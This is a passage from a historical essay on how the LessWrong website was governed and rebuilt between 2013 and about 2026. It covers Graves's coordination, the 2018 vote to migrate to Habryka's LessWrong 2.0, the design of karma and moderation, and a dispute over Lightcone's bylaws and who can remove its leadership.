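In the same discussion, Graves estimated that getting the site to where he wanted it would cost about $10,000, or 100 hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Viliam, the former moderator, thought $100,000 or more was realistic and offered to rewrite the whole site in a year for roughly that amount. Graves explained that, before he began to coordinate the work, some people had felt entitled to design changes and others to spend money, but neither group had felt entitled to do both, and both had more important things to do. That is probably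 the best short description of how LessWrong was run between 2013 and 2016. It also suggests that the site lacked someone willing to commit funds more than it lacked the funds themselves.

### The Administration page

The LessWrong Wiki had a page headed "Administration" that listed who was responsible for what. It has no date, but it includes lesserwrong.com, the address of the rebuilt site's beta, so someone was still editing it in mid-2017 or later. It calls Yudkowsky "Departed Spiritual leader" and Graves "Benevolent dictator and codebase owner". A user called Elo, who had been discussing the renovation with other volunteers since early 2016, appears as "Community administrator and hat wearer". The page lists Trike as the host and MIRI as the funder. It also names an owner for each of the site's assets, or puts question marks where its editor did not know.

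| Owner given | Assets |
|---|---|
| Elo | Both web addresses (the old site's and the beta's), the forums, the visitor statistics |
| malcolmocean | The online study room |
| Question marks, with Trike as a guess | The site's email, the GitHub account |
| Question marks only | The wiki, the Reddit forum, the Twitter account |

Elo almost certainly did not legally own lesswrong.com, since the later team page gives MIRI as the domain's owner. "Owner" most likely means the person who looked after something, or whom users should contact about it. A meaning based on legal title or on holding the password to the domain's settings would not fit the discussion forums, which had no separate title or password. Graves's entry also supports the likelier meaning, since it calls him the "codebase owner" although the owner of the GitHub account that held the code is unknown and might be Trike.

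Whoever filled in the page's table knew the site well enough to list its visitor statistics and online study room, but could not find out who controlled its email or the wiki that hosted the table.

### What Graves achieved

Graves allowed link posts, closed most of Main, and became the one person volunteers could ask. He also stopped the mass downvoting by turning off downvotes in December 2016, though he later thought this might have slowed the revival. Salamon's post had brought back some of the old writers for a week or two. By 19 January 2017, when *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* appeared, the excitement had worn off and users were complaining about weak comments and link posts without descriptions.

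In that thread Graves announced two decisions that mattered more than any of the repairs. He and his collaborators were creating an organisation with LessWrong as its main project, because until then the site had been "no org's top focus". They would also abandon the old code and build a new site on Telescope, a newer open-source program that Alexandros had recommended in November, and pay an ordinary hosting company to run it. Graves had previously been reluctant to do this because it was easier to make small changes to the old site and see how they worked. But moving to new software and servers would mean that a Trike developer no longer had to approve each change, a requirement that neither the February mandate nor the acclamation had removed.

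He optimistically estimated that they would be ready to move the database in two weeks, and that the move would take perhaps another week. He said he did not know how much to multiply that estimate by. The public beta opened eight months later, after Oliver Habryka had joined and done most of the work.

Graves blamed himself for the slow progress. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Graves (2017) wrote that he had taken on the job of organising improvements but "was missing some of the core skills" and never quite had the time to make it his top priority. The record mostly supports him. There is no sign that Yudkowsky, Soares or Fallshaw ever overruled him, and nobody stopped him when he decided to abandon the old code. But he was generous to the people who had appointed him. They gave a part-time volunteer responsibility for the site and left the servers with a company that had other priorities,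 so even a more skilled organiser would have spent a lot of time waiting.

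## The handover to Oliver Habryka's team, 2017 to 2018

By January 2017 Graves had plans for a new organisation and a new site, but nobody to work on them full-time. During the first half of that year he talked to Oliver Habryka, who joined the project and became its main developer around mid-May. Habryka had studied computer science and mathematics at Berkeley. He had also been strategic director of the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do good as effectively as possible, and had run its EA Global conferences in 2015 and 2016.

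### The team and its money

The closed beta began in June 2017 at lesserwrong.com, with a copy of the old site's database. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), the post that explained the project to its first testers, Habryka and Ben Pace worked on it full-time, while Graves gave "part-time support and oversight from MIRI". Pace had started reading LessWrong at 14 and helped run an EA Global conference at 19. In September Habryka described him as "basically co-running the project". Raymond Arnold, who posted as Raemon and had organised events for the community since 2011, did part-time web development. Eric Rogstad helped design the software, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the new karma system and interview users.

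It is unclear what Graves's oversight involved. He still had his 2016 mandate and the users' approval, but Habryka and Pace had the time to run the site, and there is no sign that he overruled them.

CEA gave the project $80,000 and Rogstad gave $10,000 to cover salaries and running costs. The total was nine times Graves's November 2016 estimate of the work's cost, and close to the $100,000 that Viliam had thought more realistic. It seems to be the first published figure for money given specifically to LessWrong. MIRI's contribution was apparently Graves's time.

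Legally, the project was part of CFAR, which handled its accounts and let donors claim tax deductions. Most of Habryka's money came from a former employer, and he was an instructor at CFAR, according to LessWrong's team page. These connections probably made the project easier to start, and neither organisation seems to have asked for control in return. The team page describes the team as having "full autonomy" from CFAR, including over decisions about the site.

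### New code and new moderators

The team replaced the old code because it was hard to change. Almost every programmer who had tried to contribute to it had given up, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. The new site used current, well-documented tools, including Vulcan, the renamed Telescope software that Graves had chosen in January. Habryka wrote that he could now build a feature like link posts in an afternoon, when it used to take three weeks of collecting permissions and hiring a contractor. Graves had waited even longer for link posts, about seven months.

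The moderation plans were a response to the burnout of the old volunteers. A large group of trusted users, which the team called the Sunshine Regiment, would hide comments and temporarily suspend heated threads when needed. Users with enough karma would be able to flag spam, which would then be visible only to moderators until a moderator had checked it. Trusted authors would moderate the discussions of their own posts. The team hoped this would appeal to writers like Scott Alexander, who valued the independence of a personal blog, and that different styles of moderation would compete.

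In 2018, authors gained the power to ban users from commenting on their posts. They needed 50 karma to do this on their personal blog posts and 2,000 on their front-page posts, according to *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), a long criticism of how Habryka later used his own powers.

Habryka and Arnold also built the tools that moderators had wanted since 2014. Moderators would be able to see who had upvoted a post, look up an account's IP address, and set all of a user's votes to zero, including past ones. With these tools, a moderator could have compared the accounts Azathoth123 and Eugine_Nier on LessWrong itself, without relying on records from Alexander's blog.

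Another change gave users with more karma more powerful votes. At first, a vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so users with 25 karma cast votes worth 2 points and users with 625 karma cast votes worth 4. This favoured experienced users, but it did not solve the problem of multiple accounts. One account with 3,125 karma had a vote worth 5 points, while the same karma spread evenly over five accounts gave votes worth 20 points in total.

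Habryka called the formula a very simple heuristic. He was experimenting with an alternative, "eigenkarma", in which the weight of a person's vote depends on how much other trusted users have upvoted that person. This definition is circular, but the weights can be calculated with linear algebra, as in Google's original method of ranking web pages. One reader advised him to start the calculation from a few accounts named in the site's settings, because attackers could easily use fake accounts to manipulate a system that treated every account equally.

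The team also took over editorial direction. Under Habryka's plan, a new post would first appear only on its author's page, and moderators or high-karma users could then promote it to the front page. Moderators and editors would choose about three posts a week for a featured section with its own email feed. This system would let newcomers write naive first posts without making everyone read them. The front page would also display a core collection of writing, initially Yudkowsky's Sequences, his Harry Potter novel and a selection of Alexander's essays. The team continued to discourage politics and added a guideline against posts written mainly to rally people to action.

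### The vote of March 2018

The open beta began on 20 September 2017, when anyone could create an account or claim an old one. Graves had promised in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* that veteran users would vote at the end of the beta on whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. He thought the project needed an "escape valve" in case it went in the wrong direction.

He opened the vote on 11 March 2018. Anyone who had at least 1,000 karma on 13 September 2017 could vote, and the team sent each of them a link by email or private message. They could vote to migrate the new site to the old address or to archive LessWrong. The migration would not happen if more than half of the votes were against it.

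Voters could not choose to keep the old site running. Graves still worried, as he had in 2015, that a nearly empty site would give newcomers a poor impression of the community. Trike had also struggled to install security updates on the old system and no longer wanted to be responsible for it.

The vote closed after about a week, and the team announced the result on 21 March.

| Choice | Users | Share of votes | Share of eligible users |
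|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate | 102 | 87% | 27% |
| Archive | 15 | 13% | 4% |
| Neither | 259 | | 69% |
| Total eligible | 376 | | |

Turnout was 31%, so the large majority among voters was only about a quarter of the electorate. The result is weak evidence of enthusiasm but fairly good evidence that few people objected. Many of the 376 eligible voters had earned their karma years before and had probably stopped visiting. Blocking the migration would have taken another 88 votes against it, about a third of everyone who had not chosen either option. Fake accounts probably did not decide the result, because the margin was 87 votes and Graves had thought Eugine_Nier might hold twenty accounts.

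The form's limited options were a bigger weakness. One voter wanted to "migrate later", after the team had fixed the comment editor, and left both boxes empty because the form did not offer that choice. The editor mixed two ways of formatting text and could break links that contained underscores. Habryka replied that voters could add comments to the form, and that if many of them made their support conditional on one repair, it would make sense to make that repair first. He strongly preferred to migrate immediately. The team did not publish a count of such comments, so some of the 102 votes may have been for migrating later.

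Other users had practical objections. The organiser of a San Francisco meetup wrote that lesswrong.com was the group's main source of newcomers, and the new site had only just acquired a basic page for meetups. Another person was so disappointed by the new site that they would have preferred an archive. Some critics still voted to migrate. One disliked the new site's design and heavy use of JavaScript, but wrote that the conversation had already moved there. Another pointed out that an archive would leave authors unable to edit their old posts. Readers who disliked the new interface could use GreaterWrong instead, though the official site had about thirty times as much traffic.

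One user also missed the vote by a few hours because they visited just over seven days after it opened. Habryka apologised and agreed that a longer vote might have been better.

### The end of Trike's role

The team scheduled the switch for the evening of 22 March 2018. At 6 pm Pacific time, Trike would take a final copy of the database and send it to the team. An hour later, lesswrong.com would start pointing to the team's server instead of Trike's. The new site would stay online while it imported the latest posts and comments from the old one. Links to old posts would redirect to the new copies, and users would keep the karma they had earned on both sites.

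The database Habryka's team received included private messages and users' email addresses as well as public posts. The team's administrators no longer had to ask Trike for voting records.

MIRI still owned lesswrong.com after the switch, so *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* is slightly misleading in calling the vote a "devil's bargain" in which the community handed over the domain name. Users had voted on which site would appear at the address, and MIRI could still point it elsewhere. The post's criticism of informal power is stronger. It argues that the people who maintained the website gained authority over its culture because they had access to the database, when they should have had to earn it by writing persuasively.

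### Did users vote for Habryka?

Habryka's later accounts give him a more central role in the handover than the announcement of the vote did. In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that MIRI had wanted to turn the site into a read-only archive, that he had offered to revive it, and that high-karma users had then voted on whether to continue under his management. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he described the 2018 choice as one between an archive and the new platform "with me as head-admin".

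The public record only partly supports the claim about MIRI. In December 2015 Graves, who did not yet work at MIRI, argued for an archive, while Soares, the head of MIRI, was willing to pay for changes and soon helped authorise the renovation. But Graves wrote in the 2018 announcement that the "original dominant plan", before he got involved, had been to replace LessWrong with static pages. He did not say who favoured it, but MIRI owned the domain and would have had to agree. Most likely, people at MIRI expected to archive the site if nobody came forward to run it, and were content to let someone try. Habryka may also have known of private conversations that were less favourable to a revival. But he left out Graves, who had been trying to revive the site for more than a year before Habryka became its main developer.

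Habryka's claim about his own management goes further than the announcement did. Wei Dai, a long-standing user, quoted the paragraph of the announcement in which Graves introduced the team. Graves described himself as something like its "senior rationalist" and credited the actual work to "a combination of Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold, and Ben Pace". He did not call Habryka the head of anything. Wei Dai had not paid much attention to the team's structure in the following years, and was surprised to read Habryka's remark that LessWrong was approximately his forum.

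Voters who had followed the beta would have known that Habryka was in charge of it, since he had described himself as the project's primary developer in his long explanation of the plans in September 2017. They could reasonably have expected him to keep running it, but they did not vote on giving him the final say over moderation. Graves was the only person users had acclaimed as dictator, and years later LessWrong's team page still listed him as "Admin (BDFL)", with Habryka as project lead. Arnold joked there that Graves had become the "meta-king", whose authority flowed through the rest of the team.

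Habryka has relied on that authority. He wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz* that LessWrong's traditional standard of moderation was "unilateral dictatorship awarded to a head admin". He considered appointing independent judges for serious cases but decided that one person should be responsible for the result. He was comfortable with so few checks partly because anyone who disliked LessWrong could go elsewhere. His critic answered that in 2017 he had endorsed Salamon's case for a single place where the whole community could talk, which makes leaving a poor remedy. That objection has some merit, although the same critic conceded that things would not have been better without LessWrong 2.0.

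### Recovery and independence

Activity on the site recovered. Ruben Bloom wrote in *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019) that it had risen from its low point in 2015 and 2016 and stayed steady since the relaunch. Bloom had joined the team that year, so he was hardly neutral, but Nuño Sempere, who evaluated the organisation from outside in 2021, also concluded that the community had recovered.

Later growth was much larger. In a funding appeal from about 2024, the team's organisation, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, reported increases of three to nine times on most measures since 2018. The site had about 22 million page views in 2025, or roughly 60,000 a day, which is about four times as many as on the old site's best days, if the two counts are comparable. The new software and full-time staff probably made this possible, but public interest in AI also grew greatly over the same years,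 and nobody has separated the two effects.

The team announced its new name on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's reference page *Lightcone Infrastructure*. By then it wanted to support people working on the long-term future more generally, and it later ran offices and a conference venue in Berkeley as well as the website. Around the time of the funding appeal, Habryka moved the work out of CFAR into a separate nonprofit. The nonprofit's planned annual budget included $1.4 million for LessWrong and related online projects, more than fifteen times the $90,000 that supported the project in 2017.

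### Who could dismiss Habryka

Lightcone needed its own board after it left CFAR. Habryka appointed Graves and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, to serve on it with him. In *Banning Said Achmiz*, he suggested that users who wanted him removed could persuade Yudkowsky to make someone else head moderator, or persuade Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He admitted that the process was less clear than he would have liked.

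Wei Dai then read the bylaws that Lightcone had filed with the State of California. The bylaws made Habryka the nonprofit's only member and gave him "the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause". The board could have as few as one director, so Habryka could dismiss Graves and Kokotajlo and govern alone. The exchange must date from November 2025 or later, because Wei Dai checked the document with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that month.

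Habryka at first replied that Wei Dai had misread the bylaws, and quoted a clause that made every director a member, which would have given the three of them equal power to remove one another. Wei Dai accepted this, but then found that the clause applied only if the existing member and any successors had died, resigned or become incapacitated without naming a replacement. Habryka answered that he had not known this. He said he had believed that the other two directors could fire him and that he could not fire them, and had told them so when he invited them to join.

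The board could still dismiss Habryka as chief executive, as Wei Dai pointed out, but he could then remove the directors and give himself the job back. Wei Dai suggested that Habryka resign as member, either without naming a successor or after naming all three directors as successors. Habryka thought it might be enough to amend the bylaws and add the other two directors as members, and he promised to look into it within a week or two. No amendment or correction from 2026 has been found, so it is unclear whether he has given up the power.

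MIRI's ownership of the domain is a separate check. Wei Dai noted that MIRI also held the licence to the site's content, and could in principle find another team if a dispute became serious. He guessed that the new team would have to write its own software or license GreaterWrong's. This may be too pessimistic, since Lightcone has published its code and the EA Forum already runs on it. A new team would find it harder to get a current copy of the database, with its accounts, votes and private messages, unless Lightcone agreed to hand it over as Trike did in 2018.
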